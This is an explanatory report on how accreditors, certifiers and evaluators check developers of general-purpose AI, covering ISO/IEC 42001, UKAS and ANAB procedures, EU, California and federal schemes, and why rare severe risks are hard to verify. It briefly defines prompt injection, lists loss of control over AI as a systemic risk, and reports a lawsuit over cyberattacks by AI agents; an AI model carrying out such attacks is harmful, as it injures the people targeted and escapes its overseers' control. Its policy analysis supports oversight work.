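# Accreditation bodies for general-purpose AI: emerging risks, capabilities and incentives

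## What does an accreditation body do?

An accreditation body, or accreditor, assesses whether laboratories, inspectors and certifiers are competent and impartial, and publicly attests to this for each kind of task they perform. Laboratories test products, inspectors examine them, and certifiers confirm in writing that a product or company meets stated requirements. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the British national accreditor, covers medical laboratories, biobanks, calibration laboratories and many kinds of certifier, according to its published list for applicants.

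In the past few years, accreditors have also begun to accredit firms that assess the makers of general-purpose AI, which means models that can perform many kinds of task and that other companies can build into many products. One example is Claude, a family of language models made by the US company Anthropic. A single Claude model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about a medicine.

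Much of the worry about general-purpose AI models concerns harms with a short record or none. An emerging risk is one that has shown first signs but whose size and causes are unsettled. Emotional dependence on chatbots is one example, since doctors and researchers have described cases but nobody has established how common it is or how much of it the chatbot causes. A prospective risk is one that nobody has yet observed but that people expect from possible future capabilities or uses. An example is an AI model guiding a person without scientific training through making a pandemic virus, which has no case on record. Accreditors have mostly dealt with assessors of products whose faults are well known, and it is unclear whether they can vouch for people who look for emerging and prospective risks.

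### The chain behind one certificate

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. According to Anthropic (2025), Schellman Compliance issued the certificate, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States had accredited Schellman as a certifier. Other accreditation bodies evaluate ANAB.

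A *standard* is a published document of agreed requirements. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so an auditor's checklist consists mostly of the "shall" sentences. *Conformity assessment* means showing that something meets such requirements. *AI Certification*, by Susanne Kuch and Raoul Kirmes of the German accreditor DAkkS, distinguishes three ways of doing this: the company can assess itself (first party), an interested user can do it (second party), or an independent body can (third party), as Schellman did.

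*Testing* means measuring a property of an object by a set procedure. A laboratory that asked Claude a fixed series of questions and reported the error rate would be testing it. An *audit*, in the ISO sense relevant to Anthropic's certificate, examines how an organisation works by reviewing its documents and records and interviewing its staff. Writers on AI use the word more broadly. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente et al., 2021) defines auditing as a structured process for checking an entity's past or present behaviour against principles, regulations or norms. The entity can be a person, a unit of an organisation or a technical system. An "AI audit" may therefore be a test of a model that does not examine the company at all.

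*Certification* is the third party's written assurance that the requirements are met. What it assures depends on the standard. According to Kuch and Kirmes, a certificate of the kind Anthropic holds shows that an organisation is competent to set up and run a management system for AI. It does not establish that a given version of Claude is safe.

*Accreditation* is one level higher. ANAB attests to Schellman's competence but attests nothing about Anthropic. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2017) defines accreditation in terms of a "formal demonstration" of the certifier's "competence to carry out specific conformity assessment tasks". Because accreditation covers only specific tasks, a certifier can be accredited for one standard and have no standing under another.

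These definitions do not require a certifier to be accredited. Under ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021), if a certified company refuses to let ANAB observe an audit, the certifier must either withdraw the certificate or remove ANAB's symbol from it. In the second case, the certificate stays in force without ANAB's backing, though some certification schemes accept only accredited certificates.

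Two further terms describe government decisions. *Designation* is a state's decision to entrust an assessor with checks that a law requires. In Britain, the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Guidelines on the appointment of UK Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2020) explain how that office appoints these assessors. An assessor designated by an EU member state is called a "notified body". A government may require accreditation before designation, but the two decisions are separate. *Licensing* is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. If a country banned the release of powerful models without a licence, Anthropic would need one there, and the licensing office might or might not accept Schellman's certificate as evidence.

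Some writing on AI uses "accreditor" for the organisation that certifies an AI system. In this report, "assessor" means any outside organisation that tests, evaluates, audits or certifies a developer or its systems, and "accreditor" means the body one level above the assessor, such as ANAB in the example. A plan to "accredit" AI models is usually a plan to certify them, which requires people who can examine a model, whereas accreditation requires people who can judge whether an assessor examined it well.

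### The standards for each link

The accreditor checks each kind of assessor against a separate standard. Kuch and Kirmes match these standards to the parts of an AI system roughly as follows.

| What the assessor examines | Activity | Standard for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's organisation and procedures | Audit for management-system certification | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| A complete AI system, as a product | Product certification | ISO/IEC 17065 |
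| A model, dataset or piece of software | Laboratory testing | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| A model, dataset or piece of software | Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 |

Schellman's certificate for Anthropic belongs in the first row. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for certifiers that work with ISO/IEC 42001. Product certification combines the most elements of any of these activities, because a certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 can use audits, inspections and laboratory tests, and must keep monitoring the product afterwards. Kuch and Kirmes consider the existing set of activities complete enough for AI, but they say it lacks agreed measures and test methods, such as a threshold above which a model counts as "robust".

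ISO/IEC 17011 sets the requirements for accreditors themselves. An accreditor must be a legal entity, sign an agreement with every assessor it accredits and meet requirements on its financing and liability. It must be impartial, meaning that it has no conflicts of interest or resolves them so that they do not affect its work. It must also set competence criteria for its staff, and the 2017 edition added an annex on the knowledge and skills they need. Other clauses cover complaints, appeals, confidentiality and what the accreditor must publish.

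Another clause calls for the accreditor to review its resources once an application arrives. In ANAB's procedure, this means checking that competent assessors and experts are available. If the applicant is a firm that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, the accreditor therefore has to check early on whether it can find anyone able to judge such tests.

### An accreditation, step by step

UKAS and ANAB follow the same broad sequence. Its fullest public description is UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021). UKAS issued a newer edition in March 2025, and its current guide for applicants keeps the main steps.

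**Application.** A certifier applying to ANAB first supplies evidence on basic matters and pays a non-refundable fee. It then buys and completes an application for each standard it wants to certify against. ANAB announces the application on its website and takes public comments for 30 days, whereas UKAS keeps even the fact that someone has applied confidential. When an applicant works in a field that UKAS has never accredited before, UKAS may set up a development project, which is likely to cost more and take longer.

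In the document review, the accreditor reads the applicant's manuals, criteria for staff competence, training records and arrangements for staying impartial. UKAS offers an optional pre-assessment that shows where the applicant falls short. UKAS staff may not advise on how to fix these shortcomings, because accreditors may not provide consultancy to the bodies they assess.

During the **office visit**, a lead assessor examines the management system, and technical assessors or experts judge the specialist work. The applicant learns their names beforehand and can object to anyone with a conflict of interest. The team interviews staff and reviews records. ANAB can do all of this remotely, and its manual's definition of "on-site" includes assessment by video link.

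In a **witnessed assessment**, the accreditor watches the assessor work. ANAB's team observes a certifier's entire audit of a real client, with one ANAB assessor for each auditor. Certifiers need enforceable agreements with their clients that allow this, so ANAB could observe Schellman's audit of Anthropic. A client that refuses can't get an accredited certificate from any ANAB-accredited certifier, and ANAB tells other accreditors about the refusal.

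An assessor who watches an audit can see whether the auditors ask sensible questions and follow up the answers. But a few observed audits are weak evidence of how well a certifier does the rest of its work, and UKAS's assessors must say at the closing meeting that they have only taken a sample and may have missed failures.

**Findings and decision.** ANAB classes a failure as major if it raises significant doubt about the credibility of the certifier's certificates, and as minor otherwise. The applicant has to find the cause and correct it. After an initial assessment, UKAS allows up to three months for the applicant to provide evidence that it has done so. The visiting team then recommends an outcome, but someone at the accreditor who took no part in the assessment makes the decision. UKAS says this rule binds all accreditors.

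**Scope.** A successful applicant receives a certificate and a published schedule of the exact activities the certificate covers. Adding an activity normally requires another application. A flexible scope lets an assessor change its methods without applying each time, provided the changes stay within the competence the accreditor has confirmed.

**Surveillance.** UKAS usually makes its first surveillance visit six months after granting accreditation, then visits every year, with a full reassessment in the fourth year. It must cover each accredited activity at least once in that cycle. ANAB has a five-year cycle, with an office assessment and a witnessed audit every year. At UKAS, the lead assessor alone can decide that accreditation continues after a routine surveillance visit, which is a lighter check than for the initial grant. UKAS can also visit unannounced, for instance after a whistle-blower's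 tip.

**Suspension and withdrawal.** While ANAB suspends a certifier's accreditation for a standard, the certifier may not issue new accredited certificates under that standard. If ANAB withdraws the whole accreditation, the certifier must also withdraw the accredited certificates it has already issued. Anthropic could lose its accredited certificate this way through no fault of its own.

### Who checks the accreditor

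ANAB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains who oversees its work by citing international standards for accreditors and ANAB's membership of international and regional associations of accreditors. Government involvement varies. The British government appointed UKAS as the country's sole national accreditor, while ANAB belongs to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation. People from other accreditors regularly examine both bodies in a process called peer evaluation. ANSI's *Overview of ISO/IEC 17011* explains that these evaluators use the ISO/IEC 17011 standard as their list of requirements.

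Accreditors accept this scrutiny because it leads to *mutual recognition*. Those that pass can sign an arrangement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own, so exporters do not have to repeat a test or certification in every country. Under its manual, ANAB may accept another signatory's assessment of a certifier in place of its own, and it then takes responsibility for that assessment. However, a certifier already accredited by another signatory must still go through ANAB's initial application process.

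Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), dating from 1977, ran these arrangements for laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), dating from 1993, ran them for certification. The Spanish accreditor, ENAC, saw no technical reason for having two associations. Its *IAF and ILAC merge to form the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2025) reports that they decided to merge in October 2019, and that the new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), admitted 156 accreditors as its first members in 2025. Global ACI took over on 1 January 2026 with a single recognition arrangement.

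Little has changed so far for certifiers and laboratories. Regional groups of accreditors still support the peer evaluations, according to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). ANAB's *The Transition to Global ACI* gives 1 January 2029 as the earliest expected end date for the old IAF and ILAC marks. The technical documents are moving to Global ACI one at a time. In August 2026, UKAS (2026) listed several new Global ACI documents that replaced older ones without changing their substance.

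The chain therefore ends with accreditors who evaluate one another. A developer normally chooses and pays its certifier. The certifier pays the accreditor application and assessment fees, and it too has some choice. For example, the British certifier BSI (2026) holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditor RvA. At both levels, the examiner is paid by the party it examines. A strict accreditor can correct a lenient certifier, but if both are lenient, a customer who relies on the accreditation symbol has little chance of noticing. With ordinary products, accidents and complaints eventually expose poor checking. Prospective risks produce no such evidence, so careless assessment of them could go unnoticed for years.

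## Which assessors of general-purpose AI are accredited today, and for what?

Most accredited assessors of AI companies are certifiers that audit how a company manages its AI work. Smaller schemes cover biometric systems and security testing, and California plans to start registering and approving AI auditors in 2027. As of late 2026, no organisation appears to be accredited to test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

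### Certificates for AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard Anthropic is certified against, dates from December 2023. According to an article from the think tank CEPA, it requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM also hold certificates. The AWS, Google and Microsoft certificates cover only parts of their AI operations, so a customer has to check a certificate's scope to see whether it includes a given product.

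An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines procedures. Suppose a developer requires staff to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. The auditor can check that staff ran the test, recorded the result and got the necessary approval before release. But the auditor does not repeat the test, and the standard sets no level of danger at which the developer must hold a model back. A developer can therefore follow its procedure carefully and still rely on a test that misses the danger.

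Such an audit is still useful for known risks, because it may reveal that a company skipped a test or ignored a bad result. An auditor is less likely to notice that a company has overlooked a risk nobody has yet seen. Certified companies can also have serious failures. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision.

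ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard for certifiers, followed in July 2025. It mainly covers auditors' competence and how certifiers govern their audits. BSI (2025) said the market needed the standard because qualified auditors were scarce and hundreds of British firms were selling AI assurance. Many of these services, it said, came from AI developers, which raised doubts about their independence and rigour. As Britain's national standards body, BSI convened the British experts who worked on ISO/IEC 42006, and it also sells certification under ISO/IEC 42001.

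In January 2026, BSI became the first certifier that UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, CEPA reports. The standard covers management systems, so the accreditation gives BSI no standing as a tester of models. In the United States, ANAB had accredited Schellman at least a year earlier. UKAS developed its scheme with a first group of seven certifiers, including BSI and Schellman, while twelve more were applying. It set up a technical committee to define good practice in this kind of certification and contracted specialists. In autumn 2025 it was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. UKAS therefore needed outside experts even to judge audits of management systems, which resemble work it has accredited for years.

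### Product tests and security tests

BSI has since moved closer to testing. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three more schemes that BSI launched in October 2026. One prepares makers of biometric systems for EU law. Another tests finished applications built on large language models, such as chatbots and summarisation tools. Testers can measure whether the answers are correct, consistent with the facts and relevant, and whether they contain toxic language. If a bank built a customer-service chatbot on Claude, BSI could test it together with the bank's own data, instructions and safeguards, but the results would provide little evidence of whether someone else could use Claude to write malicious software.

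BSI's remaining scheme assesses how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one AI product. It draws on a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and on ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to managing AI risk. Companies that pass receive a certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark. UKAS's accreditation of BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover any of the newer schemes, though a buyer who knows BSI as an accredited certifier could easily assume that it does.

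CREST, a non-profit body for the cybersecurity industry, runs two accreditations with similar names for firms that do security testing, where hired experts try to break into a client's computer systems. In July 2026 CREST launched an accreditation for firms that use AI as a tool in this work, and Professional Security lists the first ten to obtain it. CREST checks that these firms use AI responsibly and securely and that people remain accountable for the results. The system they test may be an ordinary office network with no AI in it.

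CREST's accreditation for the security testing of AI itself followed in August 2026. It is more relevant to general-purpose AI, since an attacker who finds a weakness in an AI system may be able to steal data or get round its safeguards. But security testing deals mainly with what an attacker can do to a system. Skill in finding security holes is only partly relevant to the many severe risks that concern what a person could do with a model's help, or what a model might do on its own.

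Singapore has announced a programme to accredit firms that test AI applications. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, planned to launch its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in the third quarter of 2026. Whether it opened on schedule is unconfirmed. The foundation would assess testing firms against a common standard, list those that passed and help them meet potential customers.

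The programme grew out of a trial that began in February 2025 and covered 30 applications from 14 sectors. The risks examined included prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI system reading it acts against its user's wishes. Singapore's testers would work for organisations that use AI in fields such as healthcare, finance and hiring. They could learn a lot about the faults of such products without ever testing whether the underlying model has dangerous scientific knowledge.

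### The European Union's two kinds of oversight

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. Member states designate assessors, called notified bodies, which work only on high-risk systems. The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use, for example in hiring or credit scoring. Providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. Outside assessment applies mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

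The biometric category covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by certain characteristics or infer their emotions. It excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. An assessor reviews the provider's technical documents and quality management. Where relevant, the assessor also reviews the model's capabilities and the data behind it.

DEKRA, a German testing and certification company, announced in March 2026 that the Dutch accreditor RvA had accredited it to assess all three kinds of biometric system. As of October 2026, according to Biometric Update, DEKRA had not announced that any member state had designated it as a notified body. BSI was still working towards designation and ran its biometric scheme as a pilot. Its customers can use the pilot to prepare, but can't yet get a certificate with legal force. The EU has postponed the start of the duties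 for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

In July 2026 the European standards bodies also published a first standard for the AI Act, on how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEPA notes that the new standard overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but that companies cannot use one in place of the other.

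The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models such as Claude. Notified bodies do not assess these models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that arise from those capabilities. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

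Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its safety and security chapter singles out four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that signs this chapter agrees to have independent outside evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The developer may skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

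Under the Code, a qualified evaluator must have substantial expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to see. None of these conditions requires accreditation. The developer decides whether an evaluator meets them and justifies its choice to the AI Office. The exception for developers that search for a qualified evaluator but fail to find one could matter most for the least familiar risks, since these are likely to have the fewest experts.

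### California's register and verification organisations

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and SB 813 creates a higher status for some of them. A law-firm guide on Mondaq describes California as the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

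From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits that California's AB 1405 covers. These are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor registers with the California Government Operations Agency by describing its services and procedures and listing any certifications or accreditations it holds.

Under independence rules, registered auditors may not audit their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had major responsibility at the client for the matter under audit. They must describe the audit's limitations in each report and keep the report for at least ten years. The Agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register.

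Registration is weaker evidence of competence than accreditation because auditors supply the information about themselves, and Mondaq mentions no test of their skill or observation of their audits. The law also treats licensed accountants as meeting some of the independence and reporting requirements. That may be reasonable, but an accountancy licence is not evidence that someone can judge an AI model.

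SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. Under the law as passed, an auditor may apply to the Agency for the status of independent verification organisation (IVO), and must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. The Agency must publish the criteria by 1 May 2027, along with procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status. Each IVO will send the Agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and relevant funding sources. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a separate commission to write standards for the assessments.

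Developers have a legal reason to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Agency must also avoid duplicate work by letting developers reuse reports they prepared for similar requirements. These could include ISO/IEC 42001 audits, after a comparison to find gaps. If the Agency applies this rule loosely, evidence about a developer's management could replace tests of its models.

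On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year, so the register should open in 2027. The order also called for expert advice on stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies. The Agency consulted four experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

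Their advice went into *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report the state released in November, which proposes making independent checks compulsory. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the main proposal is for the state to set baseline standards and for companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

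IVOs would need a state licence. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. Developers would have to give them enough access for this work. According to CalMatters, the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to IVOs itself, so that developers no longer choose who examines them.

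The proposals cover only catastrophic risk, which state law currently defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or the activity of an autonomous system. An emerging risk such as emotional dependence on chatbots would therefore fall outside the new system, at least at first. The recommendations have no legal force, and California cannot license IVOs this way unless the legislature passes a new law.

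### Illinois and the federal government

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires major developers of frontier AI to have an independent third-party audit every year, according to StateScoop. The requirement guarantees work for auditors but does not by itself establish which of them can judge a frontier developer's safety work.

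The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the Republican Jay Obernolte supports it and that the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September 2026. The bill had not become law by October.

The White House has so far relied on promises from companies. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators have no uniform rules to follow. Under the accord's wording, the assessor could be an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier or a group that tests models for dangerous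 capabilities, although the two do very different work.

The federal government has authorised a private tester before. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute selected Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers, to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two were to develop the criteria together, and the planned tests covered areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Scale AI was a contract partner for ordinary performance testing, which has little in common with being accredited to work on severe risks.

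The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center now evaluates models through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Its authority comes from its position in government, and no accreditor vouches for its methods.

### Who vouches for the testers of severe risks?

The table compares the schemes and proposals by who decides that an assessor is fit for the work.

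| Who approves the assessor | What the assessor examines | Risks covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKAS, ANAB and RvA | A company's AI management system, under ISO/IEC 42001 | Risks that the company manages through its own procedures | Operating |
| RvA | Biometric AI systems | Risks from high-risk biometric uses | DEKRA accredited |
| EU member states | High-risk AI systems that need a notified body | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Duties for biometric systems start in December 2027 |
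| CREST (use of AI in security testing) | Clients' computer systems, with AI as a tool | Careless or insecure use of AI by the tester | First ten firms accredited |
| CREST (security testing of AI) | AI systems | Weaknesses that attackers could exploit | Released in August 2026 |
| AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | AI applications | Technical risks such as prompt injection | Due in the third quarter of 2026; launch unconfirmed |
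| California Government Operations Agency, under AB 1405 | Companies' controls for complying with state law | Whatever the state law in question covers | Register due in 2027; compulsory from 2029 |
| California Government Operations Agency, under SB 813 | AI systems and models | AI risks, in terms still to be settled | Criteria due by May 2027 |
| California, under the November 2026 proposals | Frontier models and their developers | Catastrophic risks | Needs legislation |
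| The developer, under the EU Code of Practice | General-purpose models | Systemic risks, including weapons and cyberattacks | Voluntary code in use |
| The developer, under the White House accord | The developer's safety practices | Safety in general | Voluntary pledge |

Only the EU Code and the California proposals explicitly address severe risks. Under the Code, the developer itself decides whether an evaluator is qualified, and California does not yet have the power to license anyone for this work.

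METR, a US non-profit, is one of the best-known outside evaluators of frontier models. It studies how well AI models can carry out long and potentially dangerous tasks on their own. Such groups depend on developers for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a 2026 paper on evaluation infrastructure, points out that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form.

The same is true of closer arrangements, in which evaluators work with a company's staff, documents and internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a contract with the developer will usually set the terms of this work. A developer's invitation may reflect an evaluator's good reputation, but it is not an independent finding of competence.

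In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They urged companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. That month the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argued that safety claims still depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select.

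Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, issued by an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. These conditions help readers judge whether an evaluator was free to investigate and to publish what it found. Meeting them is weaker evidence of skill, because an evaluator with full access and editorial freedom could still design a poor test of whether a model helps people make a virus. An evaluator's claim to follow AEF-1 is also a self-assessment unless someone else checks it.

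An evaluator such as METR could in principle apply to a national accreditor for accreditation for one named test under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. The accreditor would then have to decide whether the test measures the danger it is meant to, and many severe risks have no agreed method to compare the test with.

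## Why do emerging and prospective risks make accreditation harder?

A group that tests whether an AI model could help someone make a virus is harder to accredit than a laboratory that tests cement. The cement test method is old, the product barely changes, and engineers have a long record of how bad cement fails. There is no agreed standard for testing whether a model could help make a virus, and one written today may soon be out of date. A general-purpose model also has no fixed list of uses to check. If a harm has never happened, accreditors have no record of it to help them tell good assessors from bad ones. The developer may also change the model a week after the assessor finishes. In 2026 it also became clear that the tests themselves can cause harm.

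### Standards lag behind models

An accreditor usually needs three sets of written requirements before it can accredit anyone in a new field: a standard for the thing being assessed, a standard for the assessor, and competence criteria for the accreditor's own staff. Developing these can take a long time even for a fairly conventional kind of audit, as it did for AI management systems.

| Date | Event |
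|---|---|
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems |
| January 2024 | ANAB opens an accreditation programme for it |
| March 2024 | UKAS's deadline for certifiers to express interest |
| September 2024 | Schellman announces its accreditation by ANAB |
| July 2025 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers in this field |
| November 2025 | BSI announces its accreditation by UKAS |
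| January 2026 | UKAS announces the same accreditation |

When UKAS asked certifiers whether they were interested, it said it first needed a development project to confirm that the new standard was applicable and to decide how to assess against it. UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update* reports that UKAS was still writing the competence criteria for its own assessment teams and considering how to define scopes while it processed applications for the pilot. BSI (2025) announced the first accreditation 23 months after the standard was published. UKAS's own announcement, which appears in BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), came at 25 months.

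ANAB was much faster. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*, it started its programme the month after the standard appeared, and Schellman (2024) announced its accreditation eight months later. The separate international requirements for AI certifiers, which ISO (2025) lists as a first edition, came out more than nine months after that, so ANAB had to judge Schellman without them. An accreditor facing a new technology can act early on its own judgement or wait for agreed criteria, but while it waits, customers will buy from certifiers that nobody has checked.

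Models improved a great deal over the same period. METR, which evaluates frontier models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent results by up to 20%, but the increase is still more than seventyfold. Most of the tasks are software work, so the figures do not directly measure danger. They suggest, however, that a test a model failed when ISO/IEC 42001 came out could be far too easy for newer models two years later.

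A two-year delay is tolerable for certifiers of management systems, because a company's process for approving releases changes more slowly than its models. The same delay would be more serious for tests of dangerous capabilities. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, estimate that standards usually take about three years to develop and often more than five to update. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, doubt that a standard written today would be sufficient even a year later. Their example is ChatGPT, which in less than a year moved to a new underlying model and began to accept and produce images. Requirements written for the first version would not have given an auditor any way to assess the images.

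Manheim and colleagues conclude that writing fixed audit standards for AI is harmful because inconsistent and outdated standards multiply. They prefer a permanent board that keeps revising the standards. Their conclusion seems too strong for rules on conflicts of interest, which go out of date slowly. It is more persuasive for test methods, especially for prospective risks, where a committee has no past failures to learn from and its members may not agree on what a good test should detect.

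### No fixed list of uses or hazards

To set the scope of any accreditation, the accreditor has to know roughly what can go wrong with the product. In established industries, this starts from what the product is for. Pouget and Zuhdi describe the usual procedure, in which the manufacturer lists the hazards that could arise from the intended use and from foreseeable misuse. It then rates each hazard's severity and likelihood and plots the results on a small grid that shows which risks need action.

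Regulators can be very precise about how to test a narrow product. For medical tests that detect HIV, the European Commission has specified how many experiments the tester must run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, what to record and what result counts as a pass. An accreditor can check a laboratory against each of these points.

Filling in the same grid for Claude would be much harder. One customer may use it to answer patients' questions and another to screen job applicants, and these uses would need different requirements. Pouget and Zuhdi observe that discussion of general-purpose models therefore concentrates on generic hazards, such as hate speech or the disclosure of personal data, and leaves much of the remaining work to companies that build on the model. For a prospective risk, the likelihood column is also hard to fill in, because nobody has counted any cases.

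Regulators can sometimes assess an AI product soundly without an AI standard. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices received the CE marking required for sale in the EU, more than half of them in radiology, although no standard covered AI in such devices. Pouget and Zuhdi say this was possible because the devices were narrow. Most did one job and were trained on well-defined, closed datasets, so regulators understood their inputs and outputs well enough to judge them. General-purpose models also lack a standard, but they are not limited to a narrow job.

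Some hazards also come from what other people build with a model. Developers at first assumed that models that only produce text could not carry out multi-step projects. In early 2023, outside programmers released AutoGPT, which runs several copies of a language model together to pursue a plan. Manheim and colleagues point out that no internal audit had tested for this, because auditors were considering only existing uses. An accreditor observing one of those audits would have seen competent auditors miss the next important use of the model.

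Emerging and prospective risks make it harder to define the scope of an accreditation. An accreditor could accredit a group to put a specified set of virology questions to a model and report the score. It could check fairly easily that the group can do this, but the score would leave out most of what people worry about, such as how much the model helps someone who also has laboratory equipment and other software. The accreditor could instead accredit the group to assess models for catastrophic risk, which is closer to what governments want to know, but it would have no good way to check such broad competence.

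*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that auditors cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Few organisations could have experts in all of these, and the paper suggests using subcontractors and consortia to fill the gaps. An accreditor would then have to assess several specialist groups and whether the lead auditor can combine their findings. A flexible scope of accreditation would help only partly, because it could cover a new way to test for a known risk but probably not a new kind of risk.

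### A clean record is weak evidence

An accreditor can learn about an assessor of ordinary products partly from what happens to those products after they are approved. But if an assessor has approved 30 AI models as safe from some severe harm, and none has caused it, that record is little evidence that the assessor's approvals are reliable.

Let *p* be the chance that an approval is wrong, meaning that the model goes on to cause the harm. If approvals are independent, the chance that *n* of them are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assessor that is wrong once in every 20 approvals would still have a 21% chance of a clean record after 30. Statisticians take the highest plausible error rate to be the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this is roughly 3/*n*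 for all but small *n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Approvals, none followed by harm | 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong approvals | Rule of three (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Thirty approvals without an accident therefore rule out only error rates above about 10%. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, even 1% would be far too high. An assessor that approved 30 frontier models a year would need ten years without an accident to show that its error rate is below 1%.

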